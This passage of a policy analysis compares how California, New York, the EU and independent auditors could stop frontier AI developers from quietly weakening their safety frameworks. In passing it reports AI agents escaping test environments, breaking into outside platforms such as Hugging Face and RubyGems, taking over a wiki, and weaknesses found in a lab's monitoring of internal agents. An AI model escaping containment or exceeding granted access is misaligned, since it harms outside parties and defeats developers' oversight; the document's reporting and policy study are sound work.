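The act also does not create an inspectorate. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers send it, but the act gives it no right to visit Tarn, ask for its test records or rerun the test. The Attorney General has investigative powers under other laws, but someone has to give the office a reason to use them.

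If Tarn broke its framework and faced a one-in-five chance of a single $1 million penalty, its expected penalty would be $200,000, against the $400 million it stood to gain from an early launch. At the same odds, the Attorney General would have to prove 2,000 separate violations for the expected penalty to match that gain, and the act does not say how to count violations. A lawsuit would also bring legal costs and bad publicity, which might worry Tarn more than the fine. But Tarn could not be penalized for breaking its framework if it had properly changed the framework first.

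SB 53's rule against misleading statements may be more useful here than its duty to comply. The law doesn't stop Tarn from raising its threshold, but Tarn has to give a reason, and the rule makes lying about that reason riskier. If Tarn writes that the old test exaggerated the danger, while internal messages show that the executives were worried only about a rival's launch, the justification itself could be a violation. Tarn would then need to show that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

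### The dispute over verification

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), accepts that the law binds companies to their own commitments but objects that it includes no systematic way to check whether they comply. ARI argues that enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom's own verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough."

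Defenders of the law reply that it produces a steady supply of information. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the annual framework reviews, quarterly summaries and incident reports as a continuous feedback loop, and the whistleblower rules as a source of early warnings from inside the companies.

The whistleblower rules are probably the strongest part of this reply. Suppose a member of Tarn's testing team reports the shortened test to the Attorney General and then loses her job. She only has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. Tarn must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. If she wins, the court can make Tarn pay her legal fees. An insider might know about the two-hour test, which an inspector could easily miss on a short visit.

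Still, her position depends on what she is reporting. If Tarn's framework specified two days, she is reporting a violation. If Tarn lawfully changed the framework first, she would need reasonable cause to believe that the release posed a specific and substantial danger, which is harder to establish.

The rest of the feedback loop is weaker than Brookings implies. Most of the information comes from the company whose conduct is in question, and a summary can be accurate without revealing much. Brookings also says the law creates a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate, which goes further than the text. The penalties cover missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and departures from the framework. A developer that takes a large risk, describes it honestly and follows a permissive framework hasn't violated any of those provisions.

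Incident reporting has a high threshold too. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without an injury, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Singer and colleagues mention that, since SB 53 passed, AI models have exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. Many such events would probably fall outside the definition. Singer and colleagues themselves say that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents and must strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

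According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), California enacted two bills in 2026, AB 1405 and SB 813, that create a state-recognized framework for AI audits, including independent verification organizations. Illinois has gone further by requiring outside audits in its own frontier law.

The claim that the act will produce evidence for later rules is also still largely untested. The act calls for three annual reports, starting in January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services will report on incidents and the Attorney General will report on whistleblower reports, both in anonymized and aggregated form. The Department of Technology will advise on whether the definitions of covered models and developers need updating. None of the three has to examine how developers have changed their frameworks, so lawmakers who want to know whether companies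 are weakening their promises will have to rely on researchers, journalists and the published texts.

ARI wrote its criticism during a debate over whether Congress should adopt SB 53 nationwide, and the criticism is more damaging to that idea than to the state law. A state can reasonably begin with publication if it expects to add inspections later. Leaving out inspections matters more if a federal law copies the publication requirement and stops states from adding them.

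### New York's office and its register

New York started with a more demanding bill but ended up with a law close to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to amend it. She signed the amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It has the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53 and much of the same language, including the 30-day deadline to publish and justify a material modification.

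The main differences appear in two law firms' summaries, DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) and Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| | California, SB 53 | New York, amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
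| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that one occurred |
| Alternative to quarterly summaries on internal use | A reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | A schedule that the developer and the office agree on |
| Power to write further rules | Narrow | Broad, "as needed" to carry out the act |
| Registration | None | Large developers file before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state |
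| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The new office could matter more than the higher fines. Large developers will fund it by paying shares of its operating costs, and DWT points out that the office's parent department has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade. The office can also write rules, which according to Wiley may include additional reporting or publication requirements.

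With that power, New York might be able to fix the weakest part of SB 53. The office could define "material modification", perhaps by listing edits that always count, such as raising a threshold, deleting a safeguard or shortening a test. It could also require developers to publish a marked comparison with the previous version. These rules would give New York a screening test that companies had not written for themselves, and would make silent revisions much harder. But if the office required developers to get its consent for changes, a court might well find that the legislature had chosen notice over permission, because the statute gives developers 30 days to publish a change they have already made.

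New York's registration requirement looks more like licensing than anything in California's law does, because a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The developer must renew the statement every two years or when its ownership changes. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed.

The statement contains ordinary business details: the company's names and addresses, certain owners, and people the government can contact. Tarn would comply with this part of the law by filing accurate information and paying its share of the costs. It would not have to show that its model was safe or that its threshold was sensible.

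Under a license, an agency could refuse Tarn permission or later withdraw it. DWT and Wiley describe no such powers over New York's disclosure statements. If Tarn failed to file, the office could impose a penalty of $1,000 a day after a hearing, or $365,000 for a full year. The Attorney General could seek up to $1 million more for a first violation. Together, these penalties would be at most about 0.34% of Tarn's $400 million for a full year without filing, and neither would take the model off the market.

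Registration is useful because an agency can't supervise companies it doesn't know about, and later regulation could build on a register that has dedicated staff and funding. Some advocates of licensing see notification as the first stage of a gradual move to approval in advance, but New York has not passed the later stages. Its stated aim is close to California's. The bill text from the New York State Senate describes the aim as creating more transparency, and adds that safety will depend in part on developers taking due care.

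### Whether federal law will override the states

All of this could change if federal law preempts, or overrides, the state laws. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where that happens. By the end of November 2026, the federal government had tried several times to displace state AI laws, but Congress had not passed a statute that did so.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge such laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The law firm DWT thought the California and New York laws could be prime targets.

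The White House then asked Congress in March 2026 to pass a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which some state AI laws would give way where they conflict with a federal scheme. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the main objection. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, and EPIC says the same of the commission. The courts have not settled the point. Colorado faced lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, and replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any judge ruled.

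Congress clearly can preempt state law, so its bills matter more. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Trahan's office, presented the draft as a way to "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal proposal on frontier AI safety so far, but judged that as written it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping preemption.

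The two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In exchange, the federal government would gain an emergency power that neither California nor New York has given its officials. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), also from Trahan's office, the government could order restrictions on a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and defying the order would carry penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. This power would not require a company to get anyone's consent before raising a threshold in its framework.

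Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September. Democrats then won the House, and on November 19 Trahan released a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would override state laws that protect people less than the federal act but keep those that protect them more. The full text was still unreleased ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

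Defenders of publication laws present them as a way to gather evidence for stronger rules, so the choice between the two versions directly affects their argument. Suppose California's reports and a few saved copies of old frameworks showed in 2027 that companies were quietly weakening their promises. Under the July wording, the state might be unable to respond by setting minimum thresholds or requiring notice before a change takes effect. New York might face a similar challenge if its office tried to define "material modification" by rule. A federal floor would leave room for both states to act, although somebody would still have to decide which state laws counted as more protective.

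## The case for the European Union's Code of Practice

The European Union does not license AI developers, but unlike California and New York, it sets safety requirements that developers who sell there cannot change, and it has an agency that can examine their models and order them off the market. In September 2026, reporters asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, about a proposal to slow AI development. A spokesperson answered that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

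The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, puts extra duties on companies whose models are capable enough to pose "systemic risks". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such risks. Under Article 55, the companies must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission's announcement, reproduced in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, gives examples of the risks, including biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

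The European Commission published the Code of Practice in July 2025. The AI Act states the duties briefly, and the Code explains in detail how a company can meet them. Independent experts led the drafting, with several rounds of comments from companies and civil society. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, called the chapter on safety and security the "clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

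### Two layers of commitments

The Act and the Code form the upper layer of the baseline, which a developer cannot change. The lower layer is the developer's own framework, which the developer can rewrite as long as every version satisfies the Act and the Code.

The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute reproduces online, requires each company that signs to have a "state-of-the-art" framework. For each major risk, the company must define measurable levels of capability, called tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must describe the safeguards that each tier requires and estimate when a future model will pass the highest tier reached so far. It must also explain why a model that meets its criteria poses an acceptable risk, and leave a safety margin for errors in testing. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must fix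 the problem before it goes ahead, for example by adding safeguards or withdrawing the model.

Suppose Tarn, whose model scored 26 against a threshold of 20, has signed the Code. Tarn could not delete its threshold for biological attacks or drop its promise to hold back a model that poses an unacceptable risk, because the upper layer requires both. Under SB 53, it could drop the promise if it published a justification.

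Tarn could still change its threshold from 20 to 30, because the Code requires thresholds but supplies no numbers. Ashby's upper layer included the 300-rem limit in federal regulations, whereas Tarn's uses words such as "acceptable" and "appropriate" instead of a figure. Tarn would have to justify the new threshold, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, could dispute its reasoning but would have no official figure to compare with Tarn's.

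The phrase "state-of-the-art" may help more than it first appears. If Tarn's competitors all hold back models that score above 20, Tarn will struggle to present a threshold of 30 as the best current practice. This comparison weakens if the competitors raise their thresholds too, which they might do if they are losing customers to Tarn.

### How a framework changes under the Code

A company creates its framework and then confirms it, which means adopting it by whatever procedure the framework describes. It must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the criteria for systemic risk, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market.

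The company must assess the framework at least every 12 months after the model goes on sale. It must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as a serious incident or near miss, has materially undermined the framework or the company's adherence to it. The assessment must cover whether the framework suits the company's models, now and over the next 12 months. It must also list each time the company failed to follow the framework since the last assessment, and explain why. SB 53 also requires an annual review, but not a list of failures.

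The company then updates the framework "as appropriate". Each update must include a changelog that describes how and why the framework has changed, with a version number and a date. The company must give the AI Office unredacted access to the new version within five business days of confirming it.

The changelog rule deals directly with silent revisions. If Tarn raised a threshold without recording the change in the changelog, the omission would break the Code, even if the new threshold were reasonable. Officials would already have the previous version and could compare the new framework with it.

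The timing is less favorable to the AI Office, which learns of a change after it has taken effect. Suppose Tarn confirms the threshold of 30 on Monday and releases the model on Thursday. It has until the following Monday to give the office access to the new framework. By then the change has been in force for a week and the model has been on sale for four days. This deadline is much shorter than SB 53's 30 days, but the Code does not require officials to approve an update, and Tarn need not suspend the update while they read it.

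If the two-week rule covers updated frameworks, Tarn would have to wait two weeks after Monday's change before releasing the model, and the AI Office would have at least one of those weeks to study the new text. But the rule mentions only the framework, while the Code elsewhere refers to the framework "and updates thereof", so Tarn's lawyers would probably argue that the rule applies only to the original version. The signatories agree to read the Code in line with the AI Office's guidance, so the office could perhaps settle the point by announcing that updates count. This small change would give Europe something close to advance review of any revision that a company makes just before a launch.

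A second document, the Model Report, would reach the AI Office sooner. The company must provide it by the day a model goes on sale, and it must justify the decision to release the model. The report must include the results of all relevant tests, how the company ran and scored them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each. The office should therefore learn on Thursday that the model scored 26. If Tarn had shortened the test instead, the office should learn that too.

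However, if the AI Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company may send an interim report and delay the full one by up to 15 business days. The interim report must give the company's reasons for accepting the risk, but it need not include the detailed account of its tests.

Once the AI Office has the weaker framework, it can ask Tarn to explain or reconsider the change, or use its formal powers. But it could force a reversal only by showing that Tarn had failed to meet a requirement in the upper layer. The Code allows a developer in Europe to replace an excellent framework with an adequate one, whereas Corley needed permission even for a change that kept its dose well below the legal limit.

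### The powers behind the rules

The Act's duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. The main powers, which 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, lists for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, are in four articles:

- Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and require access for that purpose.
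- Article 93 lets it require corrective measures, which can include restricting a model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it.
- Article 101 lets it impose fines.

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported the same limits when the powers took effect.

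Before August 2026, the arrangement was voluntary. EU officials wanted access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities worried them, but they could not compel the company to provide it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Anthropic had turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament about the model, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI had volunteered access to one of its new models. A Commission spokesperson said officials would make sure they got access to Mythos, if they needed it, once the powers began.

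Article 92 also gives the Commission powers well beyond those California has under SB 53. If Tarn reported a score of 17 from a two-hour test, the Commission could require access to the model and have independent experts run the test for two days.

If Tarn had annual revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $300 million, 300 times SB 53's maximum for a single violation. At a one-in-five chance of receiving that fine, Tarn's expected fine would be $60 million, still much less than the $400 million it stood to gain from an early launch. The expected fine would equal that gain only if Tarn's revenue were about $67 billion. An order to withdraw the model might deter Tarn more, because it would end the European sales that made the early launch worthwhile.

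### A recall order compared with a license

Under a license, a developer has to show that its model is safe enough before releasing it. A recall power might seem to offer much of the same protection without making every developer wait for permission, but it leaves the regulator to show that a model is unsafe after its release.

Doubt and delay favor Tarn in a recall, because the model is already on sale and the Commission has to justify removing it. Under a license, Tarn would have to make its case before the release, and the model would stay off the market until it did. Fines involve further steps. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* says that a regulation in force since August 10, 2026 governs a company's access to the file and its written response to the Commission's preliminary findings. These protections are reasonable, but they take time, and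 developers replace their models often.

The Code shifts some of the work back to Tarn. Tarn must justify the release in writing by the day the model goes on sale, so officials can begin by looking for flaws in its argument. Stan also writes that the Commission can evaluate models before their release. If officials finished an evaluation before Thursday and objected, Tarn would be taking a serious risk by going ahead, but it would not have to wait for them to start or finish one.

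A recall also restricts a company less than revoking its license would. It applies to one model in one market, so Tarn could keep selling the model in the United States and offer Europeans a similar one under another name. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers can say they have shut down a model and are using a different one. A recall cannot retrieve weights that people have already downloaded, as they did with LLaMa.

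It is also unclear how far the powers apply before a model goes on sale. The Commission holds that the duty to assess and reduce risk lasts from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment a company places something on the market, and that experts have not agreed on how the powers apply to models still in testing. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts testing outside the Act.

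This dispute matters for change control because frameworks also contain promises about models that companies use only internally. If the lawyers are right, Tarn could weaken those promises and the Commission might have no product to recall.

The table applies the five parts to a developer that has signed the Code.

| Part | What the EU has | What a nuclear license adds |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The Act and the Code, which the developer cannot edit, above a framework that it can | Numerical limits set by the regulator, and a safety report that the operator may change only within the rules |
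| Screening test | No test for whether a revision needs permission, though every revision needs a changelog | Eight criteria that measure how far a change departs from what the regulator accepted |
| Prior approval | None, for a revised framework or a new model | A license amendment before any change that meets a criterion |
| Inspection | Unredacted frameworks and Model Reports, information requests, and evaluations of the model | Regular visits to the site |
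| Sanction | Fines of up to 3% of turnover, and orders to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Suspension or revocation of permission to operate |

On paper, the EU has much of the baseline and strong versions of inspection and sanction, but it lacks a rule that makes developers stop and ask for approval. Whether the existing parts can make up for that depends on how many developers they cover and how the AI Office uses its powers.

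### Who has signed, and which models the rules cover

Signing the Code is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral have signed it. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the rules on frameworks. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

Companies that refuse to sign the Code must still comply with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may show compliance by other appropriate methods. But the changelog, the 12-month assessment and the five-day deadline come from the Code. A developer that hasn't signed could therefore revise its framework without telling the AI Office, which might not see the new version until it demanded a copy under Article 91. A signatory that found the rules inconvenient could presumably withdraw its signature and do the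 same.

Developers can also keep more than one policy. Anthropic, for example, has separated its legal compliance framework from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The Code's update rules apply to the framework a company adopts under it, so they may not cover promises made only in a separate, voluntary policy.

Companies have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2, 2025 into compliance. The leading developers have all released models since August 2025, and a framework normally covers a company's models as a group, so the extra time mainly helps companies that still rely on old models.

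The number of companies covered could become a problem for the AI Office. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes with the chapter, the experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. They also warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. In June 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The following month, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff.

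### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office began by sending formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies. Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

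In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the questions covered how companies protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. She said some providers had not received these questions because officials were already in close contact with them. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and can fine the company if it still doesn't answer.

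The first investigations of particular companies resulted from accidents during testing. In the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on October 14 that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's account of that report, the companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. The office could now require answers that it would previously have had to negotiate for.

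The office has had less visible success with incident reports. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI never filed a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a repository of shared software. OpenAI did report another case, in which its agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission would not say when it received that report, although the Act requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay.

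On September 11, a Commission spokesperson said that companies should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But by early December, the Commission had not publicly announced a fine under these powers, a formal evaluation of a model under Article 92, or an order to restrict, withdraw or recall one. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the Commission as questioning OpenAI and Anthropic.

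Four months is a short time for a new enforcement agency, and the NRC rarely revokes a license either. Even so, supporters of the Act want the office to do more. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the law, told Soares that the office has the legal powers but needs political backing, money and technical expertise to use them immediately. Risto Uuk, who works on European policy at the Future of Life Institute, wrote that information requests alone are not enough to enforce the Act.

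Nothing public shows the AI Office objecting to a revised framework, and the topics Virkkunen listed do not include revisions. The office could have objected in private, since companies send it the changelogs that the Code requires. Outsiders may never see those changelogs, because the Code requires companies to publish only summaries of their frameworks, and only when necessary to reduce risk. California's law requires companies to publish the full text of a revised framework, apart from redactions, but not a list of changes.

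## The case for independent reviewers in place of a regulator

Inspection looks like the easiest of the five parts of change control to supply without a government agency. An inspector has to understand the system, see the records and be free to report what she finds. Private organizations may understand AI better than a new agency would, and a developer can open its records to them without being legally required to. Supporters of this approach favor third-party review, in which an outside body other than a regulator examines a developer's safety practice. Reviewers could do much of what the NRC's inspectors do. They might also do some of the screening if developers showed them proposed policy changes.

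Third-party review also lets outsiders check results that are unsafe to publish, which publication laws can't do. Tarn, the fictional developer whose model scored 26 against a threshold of 20, could not safely publish everything it learned from its biological tests, because some of it might help an attacker. A reviewer could read the results in confidence and tell the public whether they support Tarn's claims.

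### What an audit would cover

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed version of the idea. Private auditors, some of them nonprofit, would check a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that already review AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, and those organizations would probably get more work if the idea were widely adopted.

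The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole company, because a model can do harm without going on sale and tests of a single model reveal little about how the company makes decisions. At Tarn, an auditor could confirm the score of 26 by testing the model alone, but would need to examine the company to learn who approved the release and whether thieves could reach the weights.

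Audits differ in how much they can establish, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels:

- Level 1 matches the best current practice. They recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally.
- Level 2 involves more confidential information, less reliance on the company's own statements and a broader look at the company. They want the leading developers to reach it soon.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

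The last item is a large gap. An NRC inspector can check a plant's paperwork against its physical equipment, but an AI reviewer relies on the developer for most of her information. After reviewing an Anthropic report in 2025, METR acknowledged that its practices at the time would not work against a developer trying to game the review.

For the higher levels, auditors would need access to staff, the insides of models, training processes, and records of governance and of how the company divides its computing power. Some of this information is valuable to competitors, so a few members of the audit team might read it on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The public would get a summary or a redacted report. The full version would go to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators.

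To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues would make them disclose financial relationships, standardize their contracts so that companies can't shop for a friendly auditor, and impose waiting periods on people who move between auditing and the industry. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

They would still give the state a role. They recommend an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. The new body would be a nonprofit, but the government would have the final say over its standards. The nonprofit could punish a bad auditor by revoking its accreditation, so the proposal would in effect license auditors but not developers.

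### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier AI models, spent much of the second half of 2026 inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Such a speedup matters for safety because a developer whose models help build their successors may pass several dangerous thresholds in the time it once took to pass one.

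According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from August 12 to October 29, took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and included about fifteen interviews. At 40 hours a week, that is roughly 1,100 hours on one question, more than five times the hours the NRC spends on its engineering inspection of a nuclear site. The NRC also carries out other inspections.

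METR called the access Anthropic gave it unprecedented. Its list of what Anthropic provided, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), includes internal measures of training progress, the computing power used, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR worked from records and interviews. It neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

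Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main analysis, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up.

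Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information it removed was confidential and could help other developers go faster. METR kept the right to tell readers about the redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

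Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that other labs could use them to speed up. His concern is reasonable, and it is also a safety concern if slower AI progress is safer. But the redactions still leave the public relying on METR's word, much as it relied on Anthropic's before.

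Anthropic also controlled the scope of the review. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped this check midway through the review, before METR had reached any conclusion. Brundage and colleagues list computing power among the things an auditor should be able to see. A nuclear plant could not end an NRC inspector's review of its records in this way.

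### The August risk report

During the same project, METR reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. For this review, the reviewers could compare the public text with a private version.

Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used numbers from the private report to calculate that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It found that the public report had understated the acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

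The small difference between 1.97 and 2 matters under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the version that took effect in July has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Anthropic reaches it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if automation plausibly explains the change. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project, read the November findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

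METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR published both documents on November 5. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Nothing public shows whether METR's findings influenced that decision. Anthropic had told investors before the findings came out that it might be about to meet the threshold.

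In May, METR (2026) had already judged that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions.

Other developers have also worked with independent reviewers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk that AI agents working inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. Bot Mutiny reports that later in the year METR and the research group Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. They found weaknesses in the monitoring system. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected the live version,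 but METR has not verified the fix.

All this is real inspection. It has found problems that outsiders reading published documents would have missed, and METR published conclusions that the companies probably disliked. If a reviewer can notice that a public report is rosier than the private one, it could also notice that a company's account of a policy revision fails to mention that a test was shortened.

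### What an audit against the current policy misses

No outside reviewer appears to have published an assessment of a framework revision before it took effect. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports and pace of research, but it took the company's policy as given. If the July policy had set the threshold at three times the earlier pace, METR could have made the same calculation, and the result of 1.97 would have been comfortably below the threshold.

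Brundage and colleagues say auditors should measure a company against its own stated policies, the regulations that apply to it, and the industry's best practices. An audit that uses only the company's own policies can't detect that the company has weakened them. The table shows how Tarn would fare. In the right-hand column, the auditor keeps the framework that was in force at the last audit and compares it with the current one.

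| What Tarn does | Audit against the current framework | Audit against the previous framework as well |
|---|---|---|
| Releases a model that scored 26 while its threshold is 20 | Finds a violation | Finds a violation |
| Gives the novices two hours with the model, though the framework promises two days | Finds a violation | Finds a violation |
| Raises the threshold to 30, then releases the model | Finds nothing wrong | Finds a weaker threshold |
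| Changes the promised test from two days to two hours, then runs it | Finds nothing wrong | Finds a weaker test |

Tarn could fix this by sending its reviewer a marked copy of any proposed revision 30 days before adopting it. The reviewer would answer a few written questions about edits that weaken a policy, similar to those New York's office could put in a rule, and would publish the answers. This would be a screening test applied by someone other than Tarn. The reviewer would need to see little secret material, and a small team could do the work in a few days.

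A proposal by Brundage and colleagues would also give Tarn a reason to wait for the answers. They want each audit finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when any of them stops being true. If Tarn's clean audit assumed a threshold of 20, it would expire on the Monday Tarn's executives raised the threshold to 30, and any customer or insurer who relied on it would have to ask for a new one. Brundage and colleagues give model releases and serious incidents as examples of changes that should prompt a new review, but framework revisions could easily be added.

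A revision that replaces one test with another is harder to judge. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people who talk about auditing are getting ahead of the science. She writes that companies don't make structured, standard claims about risk that somebody could verify or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. If Tarn said its new test was better than the old one, two competent reviewers might disagree, but they would at least know that Tarn had changed the test. A specialist reviewer may also be better able to judge the new test than a general-purpose agency, which is an advantage of this approach over a license.

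### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

A developer can end a voluntary review whenever it wants. In Illinois, SB 315 takes that choice away from the developers it covers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026. It requires annual independent audits, and the duties to have a framework and an audit begin on January 1, 2028.

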